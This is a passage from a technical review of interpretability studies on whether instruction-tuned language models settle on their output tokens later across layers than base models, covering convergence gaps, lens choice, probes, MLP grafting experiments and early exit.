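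This could enlarge the convergence gap without changing the commitment depth. The gap can be rewritten as

KL(p_l ‖ p_L) = −Σ p_l · ln p_L − H(p_l)

where H(p_l) is the entropy of the readout. If the first term stays the same, every nat of entropy that a readout loses adds a nat to the gap.

For example, suppose the final probabilities are 0.95 for "Paris", 0.03 for "the" and 0.02 for "a". A middle-layer readout of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30 has a gap of 1.50 nats. A readout of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10 has a gap of 2.56 nats, although "the" is the top token in both. So if a tuned model's middle-layer readouts were more concentrated on the wrong token than its base model's, they would be further from the model's final distribution, even if "Paris" took the lead at the same layer in both models. If they were more concentrated on the right token, the gap would be smaller. The reported entropies don't distinguish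 these two cases, and layer 16 is well before the late layers where Zhou measured the delay.

The paper gives two accounts of how the logit margin changes afterwards. According to the appendix, margins grow sharply in the last two to four layers of tuned models but stay modest in base models. According to the main text, margins follow the same pattern in both Mistral-7B models, staying below 0.3 up to layer 26 and then growing past 4 within three layers.

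The main text is more plausible for these answers. If a base model's first token has a final probability of 0.892, the average for Mistral's confident errors, the runner-up can have at most 0.108. The margin is then at least ln(0.892/0.108) ≈ 2.1 logits, so it must have grown late in the base model too. Tuning seems to make such late growth much more common, but that doesn't mean it makes the growth happen later.

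Confidence increases over several stages of training. The researchers followed TÜLU 3, an openly documented series of models built on Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the final distribution at the first token of each answer.

| Checkpoint | Entropy, nats | Margin, logits |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.63 | 1.26 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 2.82 | 1.47 |
| After preference optimisation | 2.15 | 1.78 |
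| After reinforcement learning | 1.94 | 2.02 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest fall in entropy, and preference optimisation caused the largest rise in the margin. Because a more confident final prediction increases the convergence gap, each stage could increase the gap even without changing the earlier layers. These figures describe only the last layer, so they don't show which stage changes the commitment depth.

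The chat template also matters. In a separate count, base Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors, while the tuned model made 1,630 with its template and 864 without it. Removing the template left about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, about a third for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama 3 8B. The researchers attribute the vast majority of the increase to the weights, but these numbers don't support that. The template also had a large effect in Zhou's replay.

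The counts and labels in *The Alignment Paradox* need caution. In the comparison without the template, the base model's prompt included two worked examples and the tuned model's had none, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. Base Mistral-7B has 97 confident errors in one table and 63 in another. A third table lists 1,615 confident errors for an "unaligned" base model, but elsewhere in the paper that is the count for the instruction-tuned checkpoint.

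### Subtracting an earlier readout

If wrong answers become readable at a different depth from correct ones, a decoder might be able to use the difference. DoLa, a form of layer-contrastive decoding, subtracts a fraction α of an earlier layer's logits from the final logits:

z_new = z_L − α · z_m

This favours tokens whose scores rise late in the network. If the earlier layer already favours the wrong answer, the subtraction should weaken it.

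The effect on confident errors was small. The main result is an 8.3% reduction in tuned Llama 3 8B, from 324 errors to 297. In a second set of tests, ordinary decoding alone, used as a control, removed up to 3.7% of the errors.

| Tuned model | Errors removed by DoLa | Errors removed by the control | Correct answers kept by DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.2% | 3.7% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 0.5% | 80.5% |
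| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.4% | 3.2% | 99.0% |
| TÜLU 3 8B, after DPO | 2.2% | 0.5% | 98.3% |

With α at only 0.2, the test could hardly have found the missing facts in the middle layers, though the researchers conclude that they aren't there. In Mistral-7B's confident errors, the correct token trailed the wrong one by an average of 9.8 logits. To close that gap, the earlier readout would have had to favour the wrong token over the correct one by 49 logits. With α at 0.5 and a contrast against layer 20, DoLa recovered 11% of errors but also lost 8% of the correct answers. The weak results show that DoLa is a poor remedy for confident errors, but they are little evidence of when either answer becomes readable.

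### When the two models begin with different tokens

Measuring only the first token of an answer is risky because base and tuned models may start with different kinds of token. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, gave the same short-answer prompts to base and tuned versions of Qwen3.5. The tuned models usually began with the answer itself or with "The". The 2B and 4B base models almost always began with a blank line, giving it a probability of 93–99%. A blank line was also the most probable first token in the 0.8B and 9B base models, but with a lower probability.

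Comparing when the models settle at this position would mean comparing the base model's line break with the tuned model's name. Line breaks are common and easy to predict from the format, and frequent tokens tend to reach the top of the readouts many layers before nouns do. Suppose that, in both models, a line break settles at layer 10 and a name at layer 25. The tuned model would appear to settle 15 layers later even if the two models processed every token identically. Endpoint matching wouldn't prevent this, because both models can end with 95% confidence in different tokens.

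The problem seems to be specific to some families. Yeom and colleagues measured how often a model that answered wrongly had still given the correct answer's possible first tokens a combined probability of at least 0.2. This happened in 18–40% of the Llama base models' wrong answers, but in 2% or less for the Qwen3.5 base models from 2B to 9B. So the Llama base models often give an answer's tokens substantial probability at the first position, while these Qwen3.5 models are mostly about to write something other than an answer.

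*The Alignment Paradox* reduces the problem with its two worked examples, which lead the base model to start with a name. A smaller mismatch may remain because the base model's answer follows a colon on the same line, so its first token usually includes a leading space, while the answer in Qwen's chat format starts on a new line without one. Many tokenizers treat " Paris" and "Paris" as different tokens, and may split a rare name into more pieces when it lacks the space. Models tend to need more layers to settle on the first of several pieces than on a whole word.

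This might explain part of the delay in Qwen3-8B. The tuned model commits at almost the same layer whether it is wrong (35.34) or right (35.35), as one might expect if the delay came from how answers begin rather than which answer the model gives. One could test this by forcing both models to start with the same token and measuring at the next position.

Zhou's averages are much less exposed to the confound because they cover whole answers. In a 128-token answer, an extra gap of 5 nats at the first token would raise the average by only 0.04 nats. Similar mismatches could occur later in the answer, for example where the tuned model predicts the start of a list and the base model predicts more of the paragraph. The fixed history gives both models the same preceding text at those points, but they can still predict different tokens.

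### A middle-layer lean towards the wrong answer

Deng's experiments score two candidate tokens rather than open-ended answers. They use 278 minimal pairs, short texts that differ only in a detail that reverses the correct answer. Of these pairs, 200 change a value, 48 contain an explicit negation, and 30 concern permission.

As an illustration, take "The mushroom is safe" and "The mushroom is not safe", each followed by a question about whether to eat it. The candidates are "yes" and "no". At each layer l, the calculation is

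D_l = (yes − no, first text) − (yes − no, second text)

where "yes" and "no" stand for the logits of those tokens. If the final margins are +3 for the safe mushroom and −2 for the unsafe one, D is 5 and the model gets both right. Suppose the margins at layer 14 are +0.5 and +1.2. D is then −0.7, because the readout leans more towards "yes" for the unsafe mushroom. The subtraction removes any general preference for "yes".

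Deng calls the largest lean in the wrong direction between 25% and 90% of depth the "wrong-dip", and describes it as the model committing internally to the wrong answer. But the measure doesn't require commitment. A small difference between the two texts is enough, even if neither candidate is close to being the top token.

The main version of the measure inserts the intermediate vector into a neutral prompt, as in Patchscopes, rather than using a lens. It then scores the candidates in the resulting output. The table shows how much this causal dip changed from the base model to the tuned one. The last column is a paired t-statistic, the average change divided by its standard error.

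| Model | Tuned minus base | t |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 | 1.36 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 | 9.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 | 7.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 | 5.36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 | 9.37 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | +0.058 | 3.10 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 | −2.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 | −1.29 |

The increase in the Qwen2.5 models from 3B upwards is well beyond what chance would explain. The decrease in Llama-3-8B is much less certain. Its t of −2.31 gives a p-value of about 0.02, and across nine comparisons there is an 18% chance that at least one would reach that level by chance. Llama's causal dip is also small to begin with, and it falls only from about 0.05 in the base model to about 0.02 in the tuned one. In Qwen2.5-7B, the dip rises from about 0.16 to about 0.30.

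All the models got at least 97% of the pairs right, but Deng didn't match the models for confidence. If tuning made every margin 50% larger, the dip would grow by 50% too, even if nothing else had changed. The dip in Qwen2.5-7B nearly doubled, so its margins would also have to nearly double for confidence alone to explain the increase. Dividing each dip by the same model's final margin would be a simple check.

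The preprint's own training experiments cast doubt on Deng's claim that tuning recipes explain the difference between families, because the base model seems to matter as well. The same method, ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the minimal-pair task, raised the causal dip of Qwen2.5-1.5B from 0.129 to 0.360 but lowered that of Llama-3-8B from 0.049 to 0.021. The recipe clearly matters too, because adding a penalty on wrong middle-layer margins to the training of Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced its dip to 0.043 with the same perfect accuracy.

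### How the choice of lens changes the result

For Llama, the dip is 0.72 when measured with the plain lens and 0.023 with the causal transplant. The transplant could miss information in the vector that the neutral prompt doesn't bring out. But a discrepancy this large means the plain lens can't be trusted to rank model families by this effect.

The tuned lens introduces a different error. The dip shrank when Deng trained a tuned lens on texts like those in the test, and returned with one trained on general text. This fits the objection that a trained map can skip over intermediate steps. If middle-layer vectors in the training data often favour the wrong answer where the final output favours the right one, the lens learns to reverse that preference.

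Zhou's tuned lenses could also hide some of the delay in an instruction-tuned model, because a lens trained on chat answers could learn to undo a middle-layer pattern specific to them. Zhou found a larger delay with the tuned lens than with the plain one, so there is no sign that this happened. Training lenses on several kinds of text and comparing the results would still be worthwhile.

### Damaging the late layers

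If a model's middle layers lean towards the wrong answer and later layers correct it, damaging the later layers should cause errors on the items with the largest dips. Deng tested this by zeroing what the last 15% of layers add to the residual stream. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the minimal pairs fell only from 98% to 95%. Its answer changed on 11% of the items in the third with the largest dips, and on none in the third with the smallest.

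Compression gave a similar pattern. Deng replaced weight matrices in the late MLP blocks with low-rank approximations, which keep only the most important directions. In small Qwen2.5 models, answers to items with large dips were three to seven times as likely to change. Compressing the middle layers of these models in the same way didn't disproportionately change answers to large-dip items, but removing whole late layers from Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B did.

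This pattern did not appear under quantization, which stores the weights throughout the network with fewer bits. Items that failed under quantization tended to have small final margins, regardless of how large their dips were. This is evidence against the idea that items with large dips are simply fragile, because fragile items should have failed under quantization too.

These interventions provide better evidence than the readouts do that late layers correct some answers. They also show that most answers don't need correcting. When the last 15% of layers added nothing, the model still chose correctly between the two candidates 95% of the time.

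That result can be consistent with a commitment depth of 85% or more, because the two use different definitions of commitment. Deng records the last depth at which D, the preference between two candidates, has the wrong sign. In tuned Mistral-7B v0.3 this is at 34% of depth on average, while *The Alignment Paradox* puts the same checkpoint's commitment at 85–89%. A model can rank "yes" above "no" from a third of the way up while ranking other tokens above both until the last few layers.

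On the two-candidate definition, tuning made no visible difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the only pair for which Deng tabulates both values. The base model commits at 0.479 and the official tuned version at 0.475. But this pair also showed no clear change in the causal dip, so it isn't a good guide to the larger models.

### Probes find information earlier

Probes can detect when information enters a vector, even if the unembedding can't decode it. Yeom and colleagues trained linear probes on four Qwen3.5 pairs to predict, before the model had written anything, whether it would answer a multiple-choice question correctly. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

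| Size | Middle layer, base | Middle layer, tuned | Last layer, base | Last layer, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.503 | 0.624 | 0.602 | 0.637 |
| 2B | 0.553 | 0.718 | 0.691 | 0.716 |
| 4B | 0.742 | 0.838 | 0.750 | 0.798 |
| 9B | 0.747 | 0.848 | 0.844 | 0.835 |

The tuned models lead the base models by an average of 0.12 in the middle layer and 0.025 in the last. In three of the four tuned models, the middle-layer probe is already as good as the last-layer one, while in every base model the probes improve towards the last layer. By this measure, tuned models have the relevant information in earlier layers.

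Yeom and colleagues say the last-layer probe results favour the tuned model at all four sizes, but their figures for 9B slightly favour the base model. The first-token problem also applies here. If a base model is about to write a blank line, its vector at that position is less likely to contain information about the answer. A probe that predicts whether an answer will be right may also be detecting how hard the question is, even if the vector doesn't contain the answer.

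In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of tuning at different token positions. They gave Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 models yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical. At each layer, they probed for the correct judgement in the vectors for the sentence and in the vectors for the model's answer. The tuned models had substantially more of this information in the answer vectors than the base models did, but about the same amount in the sentence vectors.

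On average, the probes did best around layer 15 for the sentence and layer 17 for the answer. Much of the information needed for a judgement is therefore present well before the last fifth of the network, where Zhou found the delay. But the study shows that tuning changes how much information the probes find at the answer, not whether they find it at a later layer.

The result for answer vectors may be partly circular. If these vectors are at the positions of tokens that the model has already written, they start as the embedding of "yes" or "no", and a probe can recover the answer directly from that embedding. A tuned model that answers more questions correctly would then score higher even if its internal processing were no better. The agreement between probe and behaviour was highest in the early layers, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

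The comparison between sentence and answer doesn't have this problem on the sentence side. The comparison is some evidence that tuning changes little about how the model processes the question and mainly affects what happens when the model answers. It also fits Zhou's weaker results on text that base models wrote, which was less like what a tuned model produces as an assistant.

### Which disagreements are real

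| Study | Measure | Positions tested | Tuned model compared with base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Late convergence gap | Whole texts, six pairs | Later on the tuned models' text; no clear difference on the base models' text after endpoint matching |
| *The Alignment Paradox* | Commitment depth with the plain lens | First token of confident trivia answers, two pairs | Up to 0.4 layers later in Mistral-7B; 3–4 layers later in Qwen3-8B |
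| Deng | Middle-layer lean towards the wrong answer, by causal transplant | One answer position in each of 278 minimal pairs, nine model pairs | Larger in Qwen2.5 from 3B upwards and in Mistral-7B; slightly smaller in Llama-3-8B; unclear in the rest |
| Yeom and colleagues | Probe for whether the answer will be correct | Last position of the prompt, four pairs | Earlier |
| Waldis and colleagues | Probe for the correct judgement | Sentence and answer tokens, three families | More information at the answer; no result on timing |

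Several of these disagreements arise because the measures capture different things. Mistral-7B v0.3 has a larger late convergence gap after tuning but almost the same commitment depth, which is possible because the gap also reflects changes in lower-ranked tokens. In Qwen3-8B, the first token of a trivia answer commits three to four layers later after tuning, but the lean towards the wrong answer in minimal pairs doesn't clearly change. The trivia measure tracks one name against the whole vocabulary, while the minimal-pair measure compares only two known candidates, so a change in one needn't show up in the other.

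The probe results don't contradict a delay either, because a probe can find information that the unembedding can't yet read.

The difference between Qwen2.5 and Llama-3-8B in Deng's results is harder to dismiss, because the texts and the measure were the same. Even if Llama's small decrease is noise, tuning did not produce an increase anywhere near as large as Qwen2.5's. This counts against one possible explanation of Zhou's delay, that tuned models in general have more errors in their middle layers for the late layers to correct. Zhou found a larger late gap in Llama 3.1 8B too, and that gap probably has another cause.

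The difference in commitment depth between Mistral-7B and Qwen3-8B is also unexplained. The two families may respond differently to tuning, or their answers may start with different kinds of token. Zhou's results for these families don't show which explanation is right, because they are averaged over whole texts and the Qwen3 model is the smaller 4B. An experiment would separate the two explanations if it measured the convergence gap and the commitment depth at the same answer tokens and forced both models in each pair to start with the same token.

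## Which layers produce the delay?

To find which layers cause the delay, Zhou swapped MLP blocks between base and tuned checkpoints. Swapping the late blocks had the largest effect in both directions. However, the measure is biased toward late layers, and one of the two late effects shrank to a fifth of its size in a follow-up. A companion paper also found that tuned late layers have most of their influence only when their input comes from tuned earlier layers.

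### Moving MLP blocks between checkpoints

A graft copies MLP blocks from the tuned model into the base model, and a swap does the reverse. If the tuned blocks at some depth cause the delay, grafting them should increase the base model's late convergence gap, and swapping them out should reduce the tuned model's.

In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou tried three overlapping windows, each covering about 40% of the network. In Llama 3.1 8B, with layers numbered from 0 to 31, the early window is layers 0–12, the middle one 9–21 and the late one 19–31. The late graft takes four steps:

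1. Replace the MLP blocks in layers 19–31 of the base model with those of the tuned model, and leave the attention blocks alone.
2. Feed the same tokens to the original base model and to the hybrid, so that both predict from identical text.
3. Decode every layer of each model and calculate its convergence gap.
4. Average the gaps over the last 20% of layers, which here means the last six or seven, and subtract the base model's average from the hybrid's.

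A swap works the same way with the roles exchanged. The table gives the change in the late gap, in nats, averaged over the five dense families. Zhou left out DeepSeek-V2-Lite because its mixture-of-experts design changes what it means to replace a window.

| Window | Layers in Llama 3.1 8B | Graft (tuned into base) | Swap (base into tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0–12 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Middle | 9–21 | −0.05 | −0.23 |
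| Late | 19–31 | +0.34 | −0.51 |

Only the late graft makes the base model settle later. All three swaps make the tuned model settle earlier, and the late swap has the largest effect.

The late effects have the same sign in every family but differ a lot in size.

| Family | Late window | Late graft | Late swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 20–33 | +0.609 | −0.822 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 22–35 | +0.491 | −1.015 |
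| Llama 3.1 8B | 19–31 | +0.310 | −0.291 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 19–31 | +0.115 | −0.273 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19–31 | +0.181 | −0.142 |

The two 4B models pull the averages up. Without them, the mean graft effect is +0.20 nats and the mean swap effect −0.24. Five families are too few to tell whether this reflects the models' size or how their developers trained them.

To test whether replacing blocks delays settling simply by disturbing the network, Zhou applied random changes to the residual stream in the late layers, matched to those of the real graft. The random changes raised the late gap by 0.003 nats, compared with 0.327 for the real graft in the same test, so an arbitrary disturbance of the late layers doesn't produce the effect.

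This control is fairly easy to pass, though. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to every row of the unembedding, so it barely changes the logits. A harder control would graft in MLP blocks from a base model given more training on, say, computer code. Those blocks would also differ from the original base model's in a learned way, but one unrelated to acting as an assistant.

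### Why the measure favours late layers

Zhou measures the effect only on layers in the late window. The gap at layer 25, for example, measures how far that layer's readout is from the final distribution, so it depends on everything layers 26 to 31 do. A late graft changes those layers directly, whereas an early graft can affect them only through their input.

In the toy model, layer 3 adds (9, 1) to the layer-2 vector (3, 4), and the convergence gap after layer 2 is 0.52 nats. If layer 3 were a quarter as strong, the gap would be 0.12 nats, even though the layer-2 vector would be the same. Changing the last layers can therefore make an earlier layer look more or less settled without changing it. The late window might well have the largest effect even if tuning had changed every layer by the same amount.

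The direction of the effect is still informative, since tuned late MLPs could have reduced the gap instead of increasing it. But they may also make the hybrid's final distribution more confident, which would enlarge the gap by itself. Zhou does not report endpoint-matched results for the hybrids.

### The window audit

Zhou then repeated the experiment on the same five families with 600 prompts and 128 tokens per prompt, using the full late window and five narrower ones. The table shows the change in the gap over the last 20% of layers and over the layers in the edited window.

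| Window | Graft, last 20% | Swap, last 20% | Graft, edited window | Swap, edited window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-width, just before the late window | −0.001 | −0.384 | +0.069 | −2.674 |
| Full late window | +0.070 | −0.625 | +0.365 | −1.605 |
| Front half of it | +0.008 | −0.352 | +0.142 | −1.321 |
| Centre half | +0.022 | −0.352 | +0.094 | −0.701 |
| Last half | +0.050 | −0.443 | +0.040 | −0.403 |
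| Last quarter | +0.033 | −0.347 | −0.012 | −0.134 |

The late graft's effect on the last 20% of layers fell from +0.34 to +0.070 nats (95% confidence interval −0.048 to +0.189). The interval includes zero and excludes the original estimate, so the two runs differ by more than the stated uncertainty. Zhou acknowledges the weaker effect in the appendix but does not explain it.

The graft effect is clearer over the whole edited window, at +0.365 nats (0.108 to 0.629). In Llama, the last 20% of layers is about half of this window. If the figures are plain averages over layers, the graft must raise the gap by roughly 0.65 nats in the other half, at about 60–80% of depth. Most of the added delay would then occur before the last fifth of the network.

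The evidence from the late swap is stronger. That swap lowered the gap in the last 20% of layers by 0.625 nats (0.201 to 1.076). But a swap just before the late window also lowered it, by 0.384 nats, even though the edited and measured layers did not overlap. The tuned model's late delay therefore seems to depend partly on MLPs in earlier layers.

Another possible explanation is that the swaps shrink the gap by damaging the model in general. All five narrower swaps lowered the gap by a similar amount, between 0.347 and 0.443 nats, even though the last quarter is half as wide as the others. If any mismatched blocks make the tuned model less confident at the end, its gap will shrink wherever they are inserted. The early swap changed the gap by only −0.10 nats, which is evidence against this explanation, but the random control was run only for the graft. Running it on the tuned model would help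 settle the question.

Zhou concludes that the late window is the strongest of those tested in both directions, and that the audit doesn't establish a boundary beyond which the delay arises. This is a fair reading, though the full late window is also twice as wide as the next-strongest windows. The evidence supports a contribution from the tuned late MLPs but doesn't show that the delay starts there. Such a contribution would fit Lad and colleagues' finding that MLP blocks add larger vectors in the last few layers. Zhou didn't exchange attention blocks, so the evidence doesn't show whether they contribute.

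### How the late swap changes Gemma's answers

Zhou tested whether the late swap affects what a model writes by letting the tuned Gemma 3 4B generate text freely, with and without the base model's late MLPs.

| Measure | Intact tuned model | After the late swap | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant-register score | 4.73 | 3.93 | 225 |
| Preferred for assistant register | 94.7% | 5.3% | 225 |
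| Preferred for safety and format | 93.3% | 6.7% | 75 |
| Format instructions followed | 57.4% | 41.2% | 68 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.7% | 48.3% | 60 |
| Reasoning accuracy | 85.0% | 92.5% | 40 |

The swap made Gemma sound much less like an assistant. Its register score fell by 0.80 (interval 0.65 to 0.96), and the judged preference was lopsided.

The accuracy results are too noisy to show a change in either direction. On MMLU the difference is two answers out of 60, and on reasoning it is three out of 40, in favour of the swapped model. The drop in format compliance is 11 cases out of 68, which is more suggestive but still uncertain.

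Zhou chose Gemma in advance because its layer-by-layer effects were strong, and says that the behavioural results for the other families are noisier, particularly for grafts. So the case study doesn't show how a typical model behaves. It also doesn't show that later settling produces an assistant's tone. The tuned late MLPs could cause each separately, and a model could in principle keep the tone and settle earlier.

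### Crossing earlier and later layers

In the audit, removing the tuned late MLPs from the tuned model changed the late gap by 0.625 nats, while putting them into the base model changed it by only 0.070. Perhaps the tuned late layers need input that only the tuned earlier layers supply. Zhou's *Same Targets, Different Computation* tests this kind of dependence directly, but with a different outcome measure.

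The design splits each network at about 60% of its depth, which is layer 19 in Llama 3.1 8B. Unlike the grafts, it exchanges whole layers, with attention blocks as well as MLPs. The base and tuned models start from the same plain prompt and continue it for as long as they agree on the most probable token. At the first disagreement, t⁺ is the tuned model's choice and t⁻ the base model's. If U is the state that comes out of the earlier layers and L is the set of late layers that processes it, the outcome is the margin

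Y(U, L) = logit(t⁺) − logit(t⁻)

Each of U and L can come from the base model (B) or the tuned model (T), which gives four cells. The effect of replacing the late layers is

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_T) − Y(U_B, L_B)

after the base model's earlier layers, and

Δ_T = Y(U_T, L_T) − Y(U_T, L_B)

after the tuned model's. The interaction is the difference, C = Δ_T − Δ_B. It is zero if the tuned late layers work equally well on either state.

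Across five model families, including the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, Δ_B averaged +0.759 logits and Δ_T averaged +2.439 logits. The table combines these averages with invented margins for the two cells with base late layers.

| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers | Effect of the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base earlier layers | −2.000 | −1.241 | +0.759 |
| Tuned earlier layers | −0.500 | +1.939 | +2.439 |

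The late layers' effect is 2.439 logits inside the tuned model but only 0.759 logits, about 31% as large, when the base model supplies the input. The interaction is the difference between the two, 1.680 logits (95% confidence interval 1.603 to 1.757). In the example, t⁺ doesn't overtake t⁻ when only the late layers or only the earlier layers are tuned.

The interaction can't be assigned to the earlier or the late layers alone. The table's columns show that tuned earlier layers add 1.500 logits when followed by base late layers and 3.180 when followed by tuned ones. The difference is again 1.680. So even when replacing the late layers has a large effect, those layers may be carrying out something the earlier layers prepared, rather than acting as a self-contained mechanism.

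The effect also reaches the top token. When the earlier layers came from the tuned model, replacing the late layers moved t⁺ into first place in 51.3% of cases. When the earlier layers came from the base model, the replacement changed the top token in 48.6% of cases but moved t⁺ into first place in only 22.3%. So in about a quarter of all cases, the tuned late layers moved a token other than t⁺ into first place when they followed the base model's earlier layers.

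The result doesn't depend on the exact split. The interaction was positive in all five families at every boundary from 40% of depth to the last layer, where it was still +0.340. A rotation of the residual stream can't explain the result, because aligning the two models' states with the best-fitting rotation left the interaction almost unchanged. However, the first disagreement is an unusual position. The interaction was only 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements, and most tokens in an answer aren't disagreements.

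These experiments measure the margin between two tokens in the final output, not settling depth. Suppose t⁺ leads every readout from layer 22 onwards. If the late layers raise its lead from 1 logit to 3, the margin grows but the commitment depth stays the same. A positive interaction is therefore not evidence that a model settles later. Measuring the late convergence gap in the same four cells would test whether the interaction also appears in settling.

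### Seven descendants of one base model

Zhou applied the same test to seven released models that different teams had trained from Llama 3.1 8B, using one set of 1,400 prompts.

| Model | Further training | Interaction, logits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | Mathematics | −0.535 |
| TÜLU 3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | +0.458 |
| R1-Distill | Imitation of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 | +1.391 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | Meta's own instruction tuning | +1.570 |
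| Hermes 3 | General instruction tuning | +1.646 |
| TÜLU 3 | As above, plus preference optimisation | +1.732 |
| TÜLU 3 | As above, plus reinforcement learning | +2.202 |

On mathematics prompts, OpenMath2's late layers added 3.430 logits when they followed the base model's earlier layers and 3.275 when they followed its own. The two effects are similar in size, so a late change can be large without depending on tuned earlier layers.

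More training doesn't automatically create the dependence. Zhou trained the same base model further on code or biomedical text. Each version predicted new text from its domain nearly 5% better, but on the common prompts their interactions were −0.002 and +0.018 logits. These near-zero values also show that choosing positions where two models disagree doesn't guarantee a positive result. The biomedical model reached +0.283 on biomedical prompts, so the dependence can be specific to one kind of text. The code and biomedical models would make good donors for the harder graft control.

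In TÜLU 3, the largest increase came with preference optimisation. But the checkpoints first disagree with the base model at different positions and over different tokens, so the increases don't isolate the effect of each stage, and Zhou doesn't treat them as if they did.

### Familiar instructions and invented codes

The released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also compared two fine-tunes that differed in only one. Both learned to give the same answers in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and the answer spelled backwards. One learned them from ordinary instructions, and the other from invented codes such as "::DAX::". The problems, target responses and number of training steps were the same. Both fine-tunes gave at least 99.8% of their responses in the right format.

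| Base model and training run | Ordinary instructions | Invented codes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, run 1 | +0.825 | +3.877 | +3.053 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 2 | +0.370 | +9.874 | +9.504 |
| Qwen3-4B, run 3 | +1.577 | +5.712 | +4.134 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 1 | −4.547 | −2.453 | +2.094 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 2 | −6.220 | −2.499 | +3.721 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, run 3 | −3.817 | +2.910 | +6.727 |

The codes increased the interaction in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.56 logits for Qwen and 4.18 for Llama. Zhou's explanation is that a base model already represents a request for JSON in a form that the new late layers can use, while a code acquires its meaning only through training. If the tuned earlier layers interpret the code, removing them deprives the late layers of the information they need.

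The difference between the two kinds of cue is more reliable than the individual values. In five of the six Llama fine-tunes the interaction was negative, meaning the fine-tuned late layers helped more after the base model's earlier layers than after the fine-tuned model's own. This could happen if the earlier and later layers had both learned to favour the same token, so that adding the second set had less effect than adding the first.

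Zhou also had to change the comparison token during the analysis, because the original rule gave different tokens for the two fine-tunes in nearly every case. Scoring only the target token avoids this problem. The difference for Llama hardly changes (+4.13), but for Qwen it falls to +2.15, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05.

Chat template markers, like the invented codes, may mean little to a base model before tuning. The template's contribution to the delay might therefore depend on tuned earlier layers that recognise the markers. The four-cell experiments used plain prompts, so they don't test this.

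### Other evidence on earlier layers

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, similarly distinguish between components that carry a learned behaviour in their own weights and components that only collect or pass on a signal. They studied simple instructions, such as writing in capital letters, in three pairs of base and tuned Llama models. Attention heads in the middle layers appeared important when they copied activations from the tuned model into the base model, but MLP neurons in shallow layers were most important when they copied weights instead.

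Disabling the middle heads in the tuned model badly damaged its ability to follow the instruction, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of that ability. Restoring the shallow neurons recovered much more. Neurons in later layers were also important in both tests, and Sun and colleagues think they turn the instruction signal into output. If so, tuned late MLPs would have their own effects but still rely on a signal from earlier layers, as in Zhou's four-cell results. This explanation is based on six instructions for which the researchers could find a usable signal, so other behaviours may have a different structure.

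Experiments that copy activations and experiments that copy weights can therefore point to different layers. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) reports that activations from a preference-tuned Llama-3.2-1B moved its base model towards preferred answers mainly when they came from the middle layers, and that early and late layers had little effect. This seems to conflict with Zhou's late window, but it concerns a different behaviour in one pair of small models, and the middle layers may be where the signal passes through.

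Laubrock found an even earlier location by joining the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. The models judged whether a person or an AI had written German textbook summaries. Their scores are given as d′, which is zero at chance and negative when a model tends to rank the texts the wrong way round. Supervised fine-tuning lowered the d′ of Apertus 1.5 8B from +0.43 to −0.04. A hybrid with the tuned model's first 8 layers and the base model's other 24 scored −0.50, while the opposite hybrid scored +0.59.

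The outcome therefore depended on the lower layers, even though three quarters of each hybrid came from the other checkpoint. But the first hybrid did worse than either original checkpoint, so joining them may itself have contributed. On short chat messages, the tuned model's first 8 layers were not enough to reproduce the effect of tuning. Laubrock also cautions that early weights can carry a difference into a hybrid even if later layers compute it.

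Information stored at earlier token positions matters too. A model normally caches the keys and values that its attention blocks compute for previous tokens. *KV-Cache Patching* (2026) ran fine-tuned models on their base models' caches, and most of the conventions and dispositions learned in fine-tuning disappeared. Using the tuned weights in every layer at the current position was therefore not enough to produce most of the learned behaviour.

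*Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) tests timing more directly. It copied states between prompts to correct a model's reading of sentences like "Anna promised Ben to leave", where the reader must infer who will leave. In two base models, copying worked best at or near the layer where a probe could most easily decode the answer. In two tuned models, it worked best ten layers later. Only Qwen3-0.6B appears in both groups, so differences between models could explain part of the result. If the pattern holds for more base-tuned pairs, it would suggest that tuned models delay using some information that their middle layers already contain.

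## What is layerwise settling used for?

If a model's next token is already fixed at layer 20 of 32, the last 12 layers take time without changing the output. Early exit is meant to save that time by stopping at an intermediate layer. Other methods use intermediate readouts to adjust the final prediction, to find out what fine-tuning changed, or to decide where a training run should try alternatives. A delay in tuned models matters most for early exit because it depends directly on how soon the right token appears.

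### Stopping before the last layer

The usual stopping rule compares the probability of a readout's top token with a threshold τ:

output top(p_l) if max p_l ≥ τ; otherwise run more layers

In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) tested a version with a single exit. Kaplan attached a trained readout, much like a tuned lens, after layer 14 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. If the top token passes the threshold, the model outputs it. Otherwise, the model runs the remaining 14 layers as usual.

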